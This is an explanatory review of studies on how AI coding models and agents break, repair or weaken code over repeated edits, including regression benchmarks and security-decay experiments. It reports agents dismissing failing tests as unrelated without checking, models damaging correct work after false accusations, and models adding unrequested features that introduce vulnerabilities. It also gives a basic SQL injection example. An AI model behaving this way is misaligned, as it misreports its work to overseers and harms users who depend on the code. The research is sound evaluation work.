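Some chains of edits enter a *cycle*, in which the model makes a change, undoes it in a later round and then makes it again. A model that always chooses the most probable text can't escape a cycle, because it has no record of having seen the program before and responds to it in the same way each time.

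In one of Wang-Lin and colleagues' examples, Gemini edited a program that computes the length of part of an address. It replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k`, then reversed the change in the next round. In both rounds, Gemini's written explanation contained reasons against the expression that its edit then inserted.

Search-and-replace editing led to many more cycles than whole-file editing, and to longer ones. Some cycles contained only correct versions, some only incorrect ones, and some a mix of both. Some of the mixed cycles alternated between one correct and one incorrect version, so whether the user ends up with a working program depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or even number of rounds.

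### The urge to edit

Wang-Lin and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B to learn why a model keeps reporting bugs in correct code. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the network to the next. The researchers collected programs that Qwen judged either buggy or bug-free with more than 90% confidence. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state, and adding or subtracting some of it while the model is running changes how the model responds.

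Subtracting the "buggy code" direction stopped the editing loop, so all the correct programs stayed correct, but the model repaired none of the incorrect ones. Adding the direction produced slightly more rounds of editing, but the model also began to quote code that didn't exist, which ended some loops early. When the direction was added more strongly, Qwen said that a program that prints "Hello, World!" was correct and also that it contained a bug. When it was subtracted equally strongly, Qwen accepted a program that prints "Hello, Word!".

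The researchers sorted the programs by Qwen's own verdicts, so the direction tracks what the model judges to be buggy, whether or not a bug exists. Turning it down therefore lowers both the repair rate and the damage rate. If both rates halve, the long-run share of correct programs, a/(a + b), stays the same, but the programs take longer to reach it. To raise that share, a model has to get better at telling correct code from incorrect code.

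### Readability edits that settled down

Repeated editing was much more stable in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026). The researchers took 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a public collection of textbook algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 to make them more readable, five times in a row. As in the bug-fixing study, the model saw only the current version. They tested three variants of each file: the original, one with meaningless names and comments, and one with no comments. They also used three prompts, one general, one stressing naming and one stressing comments, which gave 10,350 edited files in total.

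With the general prompt and the original files, GPT-5.1 left 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round. That share rose to 76% in the second round, then to 86%, 89% and 92%. The model did most of its restructuring early, splitting the code into more and smaller methods. The three variants also grew more alike in structure, with about six methods per file by the end, up from three. A follow-up with 17 files from projects created in 2025 or later, which were unlikely to be in the model's training data, showed similar trends.

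In the fifth round, 8% of the lines were still changing. When the prompt stressed naming, the model kept renaming things in about 20% of the lines even in the later rounds, sometimes returning to names it had used before. Peitek and colleagues think this happened because the model had several similar names to choose from and no memory of its earlier choices.

To check whether the programs still worked, the researchers ran the existing tests for 154 of the files. They used a script to restore the names the tests expected where possible, and inspected failures by hand to exclude harmless differences, such as the wording of an error message. Of 59,489 test runs across all versions, 58,419 passed. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. Even the original files scored below 100% because of differences in the test set-up. Most of the real failures involved edge cases such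 as empty input, and later rounds occasionally fixed a failure.

This is a far lower rate of damage than in the bug-fixing loops, but the two numbers measure different things. Peitek and colleagues counted individual tests, while Wang-Lin and colleagues counted a whole program as incorrect if it failed any test. A file that fails one of its ten tests still has a pass rate of 90%. The readability edits also removed almost all comments inside the code unless the prompt asked for them. A comment may be the only record of why a strange-looking line is there, and tests can't detect its removal.

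The difference in task may matter more than the difference in models. In an earlier version of the readability study, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini showed the same trend towards stability. A model asked to improve readability is meant to leave the code's behaviour alone, whereas one asked to look for bugs has reason to change it. But stability only limits further damage, and an edge case lost in the first round can stay lost in later ones.

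### Rates for stronger models

The models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' study had no tests or statement of what the programs should do. Loops that provide this information can behave quite differently. In *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), the share of tasks completed in repair loops of up to ten steps rose steeply over the first few repairs and then levelled off. Tests also provide a criterion for stopping a loop, which matters because in *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a study of very small models, repeated refinement without early stopping did more harm than good.

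Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave models a goal but no tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions once, using the problem statement but without running any code. The researchers instructed the reviewer to return the original if it was correct, but in one case GPT-5.5 deleted a range check from its own working solution and broke it.

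*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java functions with written requirements. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models wrongly rejected 16.0% of the correct functions. Of the fixes they proposed for these functions, 17.5% broke the function or did not run. Applying every fix would therefore damage about 2.8% of correct functions (0.160 × 0.175).

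The last column of the table extends these single rounds with the formula a/(a + b).

| Reviewer and code | Incorrect programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Implied long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 on its own code | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 on its own code | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 90% |
| Opus 4.7 on GPT-5.5's code | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 on Opus 4.7's code | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 71% |
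| Farrag's six models | 92% | 2.8% | 97% |

Opus 4.7's own solutions were 91% correct before the review, already the level the formula implies. The review fixed three solutions and broke three, leaving accuracy unchanged. GPT-5.5's solutions were only 72% correct before review, so both reviewers improved them.

The long-run shares are probably too optimistic, because the first review catches the easiest bugs and the repair rate is likely to fall in later rounds. Some of the counts are also very small. With three broken programs out of 106, the true damage rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. In Farrag's study, on the other hand, some functions labelled correct had real defects, and excluding them lowers the damage rate to about 1.7%. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected only 3.8% of the functions labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5.

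The damage rate also depends on what information the model gets. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correct functions together with test reports. The model broke 4 of the 135 functions when the report was current, and 34 when the report described an older, faulty version.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, found the same weakness in much stronger models. They had 14 models work as agents in Claude Code on tasks where the work was already correct, and then falsely blamed that work for a problem. The agents could not check the accusation. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 20%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%.

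Mao and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke damage, so the rates are not typical of ordinary edits. But even one such message can increase the damage over a long chain. With a damage rate of 2% per round and no repair, 82% of artifacts remain undamaged after ten rounds. If a false accusation raises the rate to 20% in one of those rounds, the share falls to 67%.

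## Do AI models break behaviour that worked earlier when asked for further changes?

AI models do break behaviour that worked earlier, and they did so in every experiment below. Researchers gave the models a series of different requests about the same code and kept checking what had worked before. How often it stopped working depends heavily on the model, the number of requests and how the researchers count failures. The newest models break less per request than their predecessors. In large projects, agents now seem to fail more often because of early mistakes they never notice than because later edits break working code.

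### Eight requests about one small function

The simplest of these experiments is Ma and colleagues' eight-turn chain. It uses 542 short Python functions from two standard collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the requests have the same wording and order every time. The study appeared in July 2026, but its six models date from 2024 and 2025.

The table gives the average percentage of a task's original tests that passed after each turn, for three of the models.

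| Turn | Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| 2 | Validate the input | 79.9 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| 3 | Accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 49.5 |
| 4 | Add caching | 75.1 | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| 5 | Add a new feature | 75.1 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 6 | Turn the code into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 47.4 |
| 7 | Add logging and call statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 47.7 |
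| 8 | Use a faster algorithm | 72.4 | 75.8 | 31.6 |

The other three models, which have 32 billion parameters each, ended between 51.7% and 57.9%.

GPT-4o lost 14 of its 18 points in turns 2 and 3, then about one more over the next four requests. A constant rate of damage would have produced a much steadier decline. The kind of request probably matters more than the number of requests, but this is hard to prove because the requests always came in the same order. Validation was always second, when the fragile functions were still intact and the most could break. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception among the six models, as its largest loss came at the end.

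Lost behaviour sometimes came back, but all six models finished below their starting point. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71.3% to 24.7% at turn 3, then climbed to 56.8% by turn 6. Its average program grew from 47 to 175 lines in turn 3, so some of the failures in that turn may have occurred because the code was too long for the model to write correctly.

Depending on the model, the code for 40% to 73% of tasks passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start. Most of the losses in the two strongest models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were partial. Among tasks they had solved perfectly at turn 1, just under half had code that failed at least one original test at turn 8, but only 2% to 3% had code that failed all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 82% and 34%.

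### How a new request breaks old code

When Ma and colleagues classified failures by hand, nearly all the conflicts between new code and earlier requirements were of two types. They call the more common one *over-guarding*: new validation rejects input that used to be valid. Suppose a shop's software adds up the prices in a basket:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

For an empty basket, this returns 0. Asked to validate the input, a model might write:

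```python
def total_price(prices):
    if not prices:
        raise ValueError("prices must not be empty")
    return sum(prices)
```

The check looks sensible, but a customer who opens an empty basket now gets an error. Over-guarding like this made up 28.6% of the classified failures, and more than half of these cases arose when the model was adding validation or widening the accepted input.

The other type is *semantic collision*, in which new logic contradicts the old logic and produces wrong results. This function lists the items in `a` that also occur in `b`:

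```python
def shared_items(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]
```

Given `[3, 3, 1]` and `[1, 3]`, it returns `[3, 3, 1]`. Asked for a faster algorithm, a model might use sets:

```python
def shared_items(a, b):
    return list(set(a) & set(b))
```

Using a set is much quicker on long lists, but a set keeps each value only once and in no guaranteed order, so a repeated 3 disappears. The program reports no error, and the damage appears only where other code counts the repeats or relies on the order. Semantic collisions made up 26.6% of the failures, and half of them followed requests for a new feature or better performance.

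The figures of 55.7% for conflicts and 21.1% for lost context understate their share of regressions, because the 384 failures include 48 functions that were already wrong at turn 1. Without those, conflicts account for 64% and lost context for 24%. Most of the rest is code that outgrew the model's ability to write it, with syntax errors or output that breaks off. Reminding the model of earlier requests helped less than rerunning the old tests and letting it retry from the last working version, which also suggests that forgetting is the smaller problem.

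### Tiny functions and awkward requests

The losses may partly reflect how artificial the chain of requests is. In 322 of the 542 tasks, the reference solution is at most three lines long, and few developers would want a cache, a class, logging and call statistics added to such a short function. By turn 8, DeepSeek-V3's programs averaged 163 lines. However, its pass rate fell more on the longer functions, from 82.5% to 62.7% where the reference solution had nine lines or more, compared with a fall from 88.3% to 77.4% where it had three or fewer.

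Requests for stricter validation may also clash with the old tests. The requests told the models to keep earlier requirements, but the models never saw the tests, and a short task description may not say whether an empty list is valid input. A developer who asks for validation might be glad if the function rejected one. Some cases where the new code rejects input it used to accept are therefore disagreements about what the function should do.

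This objection can't explain all of the losses. Excluding the first-turn failures and every case of over-guarding leaves 226 failures, 102 of which are semantic collisions. The request in turn 8 was for more speed with the same results, yet five of the six models lost between 2 and 16 points on that turn.

The tests cover only what the function did at turn 1, so they all still pass if a model deletes the validation added at turn 2 while speeding up the code at turn 8. Ma and colleagues found only three failures in which the model had silently dropped necessary code, but their method would miss most cases in which that code was added after turn 1.

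These models couldn't run the code they wrote. An agent in a real repository can run the existing tests before it finishes, so experiments with agents are a better guide to current practice.

### Up to twenty rounds on a repository

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects. The two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The model starts with the older version and has up to 20 rounds to match the newer one's behaviour. In each round, one agent reads the list of tests that the current code fails but the newer version should pass, and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, running on the same model, then edits the code to meet them.

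The *zero-regression rate* is the share of tasks in which every test that passes keeps passing in later rounds. Most models scored below 0.25, so they broke something that had worked in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, scored above 0.5. State of AI's summary of the results, *SWE-CI Benchmark*, gives 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.51 for Opus 4.5.

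The zero-regression rate counts a single broken test in any of the 20 rounds as a regression, even if the agent fixes it in the next round, when the test reappears on the list of failures. For a model that uses all 20 rounds, a rate of 0.25 corresponds to breaking something in about 7% of rounds. Stronger models also tend to finish early, while weaker ones use all their rounds, so part of the Opus models' lead may come from having fewer rounds in which to break something.

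The instructions also forbade both agents to run tests. An external system ran them between rounds, so an agent found out that its edit had broken a test only after submitting it. Agents that can test their own work would probably catch some of these regressions.

Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of the 20 models, though each regression tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite. This is weak evidence of a general trend, since 20 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time.

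### The fall from 80% to 38%

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's own earlier work affects its later work in *SWE-Milestone*. They grouped the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each with one development goal. In one setting, the agent starts every milestone from the human developers' code, and in the other, it builds each milestone on its own code from the previous ones.

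The best models scored above 80% on isolated milestones, but in the continuous setting the highest score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) describes this as a fall in pass rates, but the score is a combination of two measures. *Recall* is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* compares the number of tests it fixes with the number it breaks:

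precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that should keep passing. If an agent makes 12 of the new tests pass and breaks 20 of the old ones, its recall is 71% and its precision 39%, so it scores 51%, although 99.7% of the old tests still pass. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the software is broken or that the agent completed 38% of the milestones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of milestones in which every relevant test passed, at 13.4%.

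Deng and colleagues also kept running totals of both measures over each project. Recall grew at a fairly steady rate, while precision soon levelled off. They conclude that the agents could still do the new work but could not stop regressions from piling up. Their definition of precision appears to count a broken test again at every later milestone until the agent repairs it, so old breakages as well as new ones can lower precision late in a project. They traced the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that inherited ones made up a growing share towards the end. One bug could also prevent a large group of tests from running.

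The agents that did worst edited the same files repeatedly without running tests. Those with the highest scores tested a moderate amount and read more of the existing code first. These are correlations across different models, so they don't prove that more reading would help a weak agent.

### Inherited mistakes and true regressions

A test that fails late in a series of changes may check behaviour that used to work or behaviour the agent never got right. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases for ten recent agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through 2 to 10 stages. The agent keeps the same conversation throughout and never learns the results of the hidden tests.

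The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. They passed the new tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Some features are harder than others, which would produce such a gap even if earlier mistakes did no harm. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents at the same stage of the same feature, the gap was only slightly smaller, at 72.6% against 29.0%. Weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences in ability. However, an earlier defect wholly or partly caused 72.9% of the failures after the first stage, according to an analysis of what the agents did.

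True regressions were much rarer. Of the runs where the new behaviour had passed its tests at every stage, 7.3% failed the final check of the whole feature. Of the runs where the whole feature worked at the end, the agent had broken older parts of the repository in 3.3%. Both rates exclude the runs that went badly, and an average feature has fewer than four stages. Across all runs, the final code failed tests of the repository's older behaviour in 11.1%.

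*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* also found that inherited mistakes matter. Inherited test failures accounted for most of the added difficulty of building on agents' code, and agents almost never repaired them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or older than its changes. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321.

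*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Tencent, found more regressions. The researchers gave 12 models 61 tasks of two to eight stages and reported failures back to the agent up to twice per stage. Of the requirements that had worked and were tested again, 11.4% failed a later check. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections. When the agent did repair the failed requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

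The same experiment suggests that working in several rounds can help. Agents finished 51.6% of the tasks when they received the requirements one after another, with no reports of failures, compared with 40.3% when they received the complete specification at the start. The comparison is not entirely even, because the staged version gave agents more turns to work on the same goal. Still, any harm from repeated editing was smaller than the benefit of handling the requirements in stages.

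The table lists these results alongside those of Cuadron and Gupta, whose agents start a fresh conversation for each request. The percentages differ so much partly because they have different denominators.

| Experiment | Length | What counts as a regression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 8 turns | The function passes fewer original tests at the end than at the start | 40–73% of tasks |
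| Chen and colleagues | Up to 20 rounds | Any test that passed fails in a later round | Over 75% of tasks for most models |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 20 requests | Any test that passed fails after a later request | 23–43% of attempts |
| Feng and colleagues | 2–8 stages | A requirement that worked fails a later check | 11.4% of requirements |
| Wang and colleagues | 2–10 stages | The finished feature fails although each stage passed its new tests | 7.3% of such runs |

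### Do stronger models break less, or only later?

Single tasks no longer distinguish the best models well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on isolated repairs to human-written code. With the same simple agent software, Opus 5 completed 61.6% of the 20-request chains in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a model that succeeds at 97% of independent tasks would complete 20 in a row only 54% of the time, even if its earlier work never interfered with later tasks.

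Cuadron and Gupta's results by model are the best available evidence on whether regressions are becoming rarer. The last column of the table gives each result as a rate per request, assuming that each of the 19 requests after the first is equally likely to break something.

| Model | Attempts with a regression | Implied rate per later request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.4% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% | 1.7% |
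| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 2.2% |

The regression rate halved between Opus 4.8 and the stronger Opus 5.5. At these rates, half of all chains would contain a regression after about 24 further requests with Opus 4.8 and about 51 with Opus 5.5. These estimates are rough because failures are concentrated in particular requests. Of the chains, 16% were completed by all ten models on their first attempt, and another 16% were completed by none of them.

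Newer models also scored better in the older experiments. In Chen and colleagues' tests, newer models always had higher overall scores than older ones from the same company. In Deng and colleagues' continuous setting, precision rose from 28% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 38% with Opus 4.6.

How well a model preserves old behaviour is partly separate from its general ability. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed almost the same share of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, 51.5% and 51.1%, but Fable 5 broke a previously passing test in 40.5% of its attempts, compared with 30.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

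There is little sign that sound code becomes easier to break just because an agent has edited it many times. Wang and colleagues found no downward trend in success at later stages when all earlier stages had passed. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the failure rate per request was 3% to 6% and did not fall as the chain went on. At those rates, the formula for damage without repair gives 29% to 54% of chains with no failures after 20 requests, close to the observed 28% to 56%.

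Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again, depending on the model. Once the repository contained a mistake, the next request was about twice as likely to fail.

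## Does code become less secure as AI models revise it?

AI revision can make code less secure. In two experiments, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revised sound code ten times with nobody checking its work, and many of the programs ended up with more security flaws than they started with. Requests for new features did the most harm, and requests for better security did the least. However, some of the best-known figures are unreliable, and models that receive specific reports of flaws usually make code more secure on balance. No published study appears to have tested how the models of late 2026 affect security over a long series of revisions.

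### Why ordinary tests miss the loss

Most tests check something a program should do, such as showing customers their orders. Security depends on what must never happen, whatever a user types. For example, these two lines of Python both look up a customer's orders:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
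```

For a customer called Mary, both lines return the same orders. The first line is a parameterised query, in which the question mark reserves a place for data. The second line pastes the name into the command itself. In an attack called SQL injection, somebody enters the name `x' OR '1'='1`. The condition becomes `customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the program returns everybody's orders. A test that uses Mary passes with either line, but one that uses O'Brien would happen to expose the problem, because the apostrophe makes the second command invalid.

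AI models often write code that works but is insecure, even before any revision. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) ran functional tests and simulated attacks on code from 32 models. When Claude Opus 4 received each task as a single request, about 65% of its programs worked, but one in five of those failed a security test.

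### Ten rounds with GPT-4o

Shukla and colleagues used ten C and Java samples that did security-critical jobs, such as checking login tokens, hashing passwords and building database queries. Static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. Each sample went through ten rounds under each of the four kinds of prompt, which gave 400 outputs. After every round, the researchers searched the new version for flaws with static analysers and by hand.

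The outputs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The table breaks down the 387 distinct vulnerabilities by prompt type.

| Prompt | Typical request | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Support several login providers | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30%) |
| Efficiency | Reduce running time or memory use | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (43%) |
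| Vague | Make the code better | 67 | 14 | Input validation (30%) |
| Security | Find and fix security problems | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21%) |

Efficiency prompts led to fewer flaws than feature prompts but more critical ones. The types of flaw also fit the requests. Leaving out a memory check can often save time, and one of the feature prompts asked for concurrent user sessions, a common source of concurrency errors.

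Even the security prompts led to almost four new vulnerabilities per ten-round chain. GPT-4o replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, used outdated methods, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together. The code became more secure overall in 27% of these rounds, mostly in the first three, but later flaws outweighed the gains. Some of the early improvements fixed obvious memory errors that the starting code wasn't supposed to have, so either GPT-4o had introduced them itself or the initial review had missed them.

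### How the database function lost its protection

The database function that lost its parameterised queries in round 2 went on getting worse under the same vague requests. Shukla and colleagues describe five of the ten rounds:

| Round | What GPT-4o did | Resulting weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified the way the function built queries | The queries were no longer parameterised |
| 4 | Added queries assembled while the program runs | They were built by joining pieces of text |
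| 6 | Stored query results for reuse | The function did too little checking of input |
| 8 | Added transactions, which group several database changes | Simultaneous operations could interfere with each other |
| 10 | Built a general layer between the program and the database | Several openings for SQL injection |

By round 4 the function no longer contained an example of the safe method, and GPT-4o used the unsafe one for the new queries. Stored results, transactions and a general database layer were all unrequested additions, and each introduced a new weakness.

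### What is wrong with the figures

The most often quoted result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Shukla and colleagues state it in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they never derive it or say what they compared with round 5. It can't be the original code, which had no known vulnerabilities, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Others have since cited the figure without its details. Agyekum and Santos, for example, describe it as an increase in vulnerabilities in general and compare it with the share of their own scenarios that got worse, although they warn that the two measures differ.

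Shukla and colleagues also conclude that vulnerabilities accumulate faster in later rounds, but their averages suggest that the accumulation slows. If each output had 2.1 to 6.2 new vulnerabilities, the total over 400 outputs would be about 1,850, not 387, so the averages must include old flaws remaining in the code. On that reading, the average sample went from none to 2.1 vulnerabilities within the first two rounds, then gained 2.6 by the middle rounds and another 1.5 by the last ones.

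The statistical tests contain errors as well. The paper reports an effect size of 0.42, meaning that differences between rounds account for 42% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes 1,842.3 units of variation to the rounds and 1,286.5 to everything else, which gives

1,842.3 ÷ (1,842.3 + 1,286.5) = 0.59

The appendix figures also fit a test on 100 unrelated outputs, but Shukla and colleagues say they used one that follows the same samples from round to round. Both 0.42 and 0.59 would be large effects, so these mistakes don't overturn the result, but they make its stated precision hard to trust.

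The counts also aren't adjusted for the amount of code. A function that grows from 100 lines with two flaws to 400 lines with six has three times as many flaws but fewer per line. This matters most for the feature prompts. Under those prompts, GPT-4o revised a function that checked login tokens. In round 8 it added password recovery that could leak information, and in round 10 it added multi-factor authentication with faulty fallback logic. These are real vulnerabilities, but they are in features that did not exist at the start, so they show that GPT-4o wrote insecure new code, not that it damaged code that had been secure.

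Shukla and colleagues measured complexity by the number of separate paths through the code. A 10% increase in complexity was associated with 14.3% more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64. Later rounds still had more vulnerabilities after the researchers adjusted for complexity, so added complexity may not explain the whole increase. But the analysis overstates how certain the link between complexity and vulnerabilities is, because it treats the 400 outputs as independent when most are revisions of one another.

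The experiment also used only one model, which had no tests to run and no reviewer, and apparently ran each chain once. Chance can greatly affect the result of a single run. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) tested coding agents three times on the same task under the same conditions and checked for particular vulnerabilities. In 22% of the comparisons, the vulnerability appeared in some of the three runs but not in others.

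Despite these problems, the basic finding that code becomes less secure as models revise it is credible. The code started with no known vulnerabilities, and tools and people found hundreds in the revisions. The best evidence that editing can destroy existing security comes from the vague prompts and the prompts about efficiency, because they did not ask for new functionality.

### More vulnerabilities in 43.7% of chains

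The *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* experiments come closest to a replication. Chen and colleagues wrote 24 small Python and Java modules, each with its own protections and tests, and had GPT-4o revise each module for ten rounds under each of the same four kinds of prompt. In 43.7% of the resulting 96 chains, the static analyser Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

That figure includes vulnerabilities of every severity. Chen and colleagues then ran another 96 chains with each of three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

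| Model | Chains that ended with more serious vulnerabilities | Average change per chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

On average, these models removed about as many serious vulnerabilities as they added. This is much less alarming than 43.7%, but Chen and colleagues did not publish the narrower count for GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the way vulnerabilities were counted.

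Because Semgrep can miss deleted protections, Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for weaknesses such as missing defensive code. It found more weaknesses at the end than at the start in 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's unprotected chains. Claude also makes mistakes, so this figure only roughly indicates what Semgrep missed.

Some of the published numbers cannot be right. The share of GPT-4o chains that got worse is reported as 52.8% for features, 44.5% for vague requests, 38.2% for performance and 28.6% for security. With 24 chains of each kind, 52.8% would be 12.7 chains, which is not a whole number, and the four shares average 41.0%, not the reported overall figure of 43.7%. For DeepSeek-V3, at least 62.5% of chains reportedly became less reliable in every task category, yet the overall figure is 46.9%. The general pattern may still hold, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

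### Three requests instead of one

Both of those experiments repeated the same kind of request. Rawal and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. They rewrote each of 792 programming tasks as three different conversations, each with three requests. In *expansion*, the user adds functions step by step. In *editing*, the user changes an earlier request. In *refactoring*, the user asks the model to reorganise the code. All three lead to the same final program as the original single request, so the same tests apply.

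The table gives the results for two of the strongest models in the study. "Secure" is the percentage of all programs that passed both the functional and the security tests. "Insecure if working" is the percentage of working programs that failed a security test.

| Requests | Claude Opus 4: secure | Claude Opus 4: insecure if working | GPT-5: secure | GPT-5: insecure if working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
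| One request | 51.9 | 20 | 51.4 | 17 |
| Expansion | 30.8 | 32 | 34.9 | 25 |
| Editing | 41.7 | 24 | 40.0 | 26 |
| Refactoring | 47.7 | 19 | 44.3 | 19 |

Rawal and colleagues report that the share of correct and secure programs fell by 20–27% in conversations, even for leading models. Most of this was a loss of correctness. Claude Opus 4's share of correct and secure programs fell by 21 percentage points after expansion, but the share of all its programs that worked but were insecure rose by only 2 points, from 12.7% to 14.7%. Security also declined, since a larger proportion of the working programs were vulnerable after expansion or editing, though refactoring made little difference.

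The decline seems to come from combining requests that depend on each other. The length of the conversation does not explain it. When Rawal and colleagues put two unrelated requests before the real one, OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct and secure code in 58% of cases, compared with 56.8% for a single request and 38.7% for expansion.

Models also did worse when they returned only the changed lines instead of the whole program. In editing conversations, the share of o4-mini's programs that were secure fell from 48.1% to 37.7%, and the share that worked but were insecure rose from 14.5% to 19.2%. All six models in this comparison changed in the same direction. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found that local edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites in a test of much smaller models.

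Rawal and colleagues tested only the final program, so they can't tell whether the model wrote secure code at first and then damaged it, or never wrote secure code at all. They did find some damage when they repeated a description of the relevant security risk in every request. Some models wrote the correct protection early on, then introduced an error when the repeated description led them to revise it. For o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o, including the description only in the last request worked better than including it in all three.

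### When the model knows what to fix

A repair loop gives the model specific problems to fix instead of a general request to improve security. Agyekum and Santos measured the gains and losses when Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large repaired cloud configurations written for the tool Terraform. They tested the models on 458 tasks under various settings, with 5,968 runs in total.

A security regression occurred in 3.3% of runs by the strict count. The inclusive count also covers mixed results, where a check fails for only part of the file, and by that count the rate was 13.8%. Many of the mixed results may only reflect how the model rearranged the file. The risk per repair was higher because many runs needed few repairs or none. Among repairs that could be compared, 5.2% caused a regression by the strict count and 24.8% by the inclusive count.

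Security improved overall despite these losses. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.1% after three repairs, then stayed about level, at 82.6% after five. Runs ended once a file passed every check, which removed the best files from later averages, so the real improvement was probably larger. Later repairs restored 36.6% of the lost checks, usually on the next attempt.

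Repairs that caused a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repairs. In 79% of the cases under the inclusive count, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources, such as a storage area or an access policy, and the new version lacked a security setting that the old one had. That percentage is approximate because a program assigned the causes and nobody checked them. Agyekum and Santos also ran each experimental setting only once and regard even the 3.3% as a rough estimate.

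Models can also improve security by reviewing their own code. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five coding models reviewed and revised their programs three times, and the average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Most of the gain came in the first one or two reviews, and later ones sometimes undid earlier repairs. The Terraform files showed a similar pattern.

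Newer models also introduce flaws while fixing others. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, in a system that scans Python code, has the model fix any vulnerabilities found, and scans the code again. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15–22% of cases, though usually only one.

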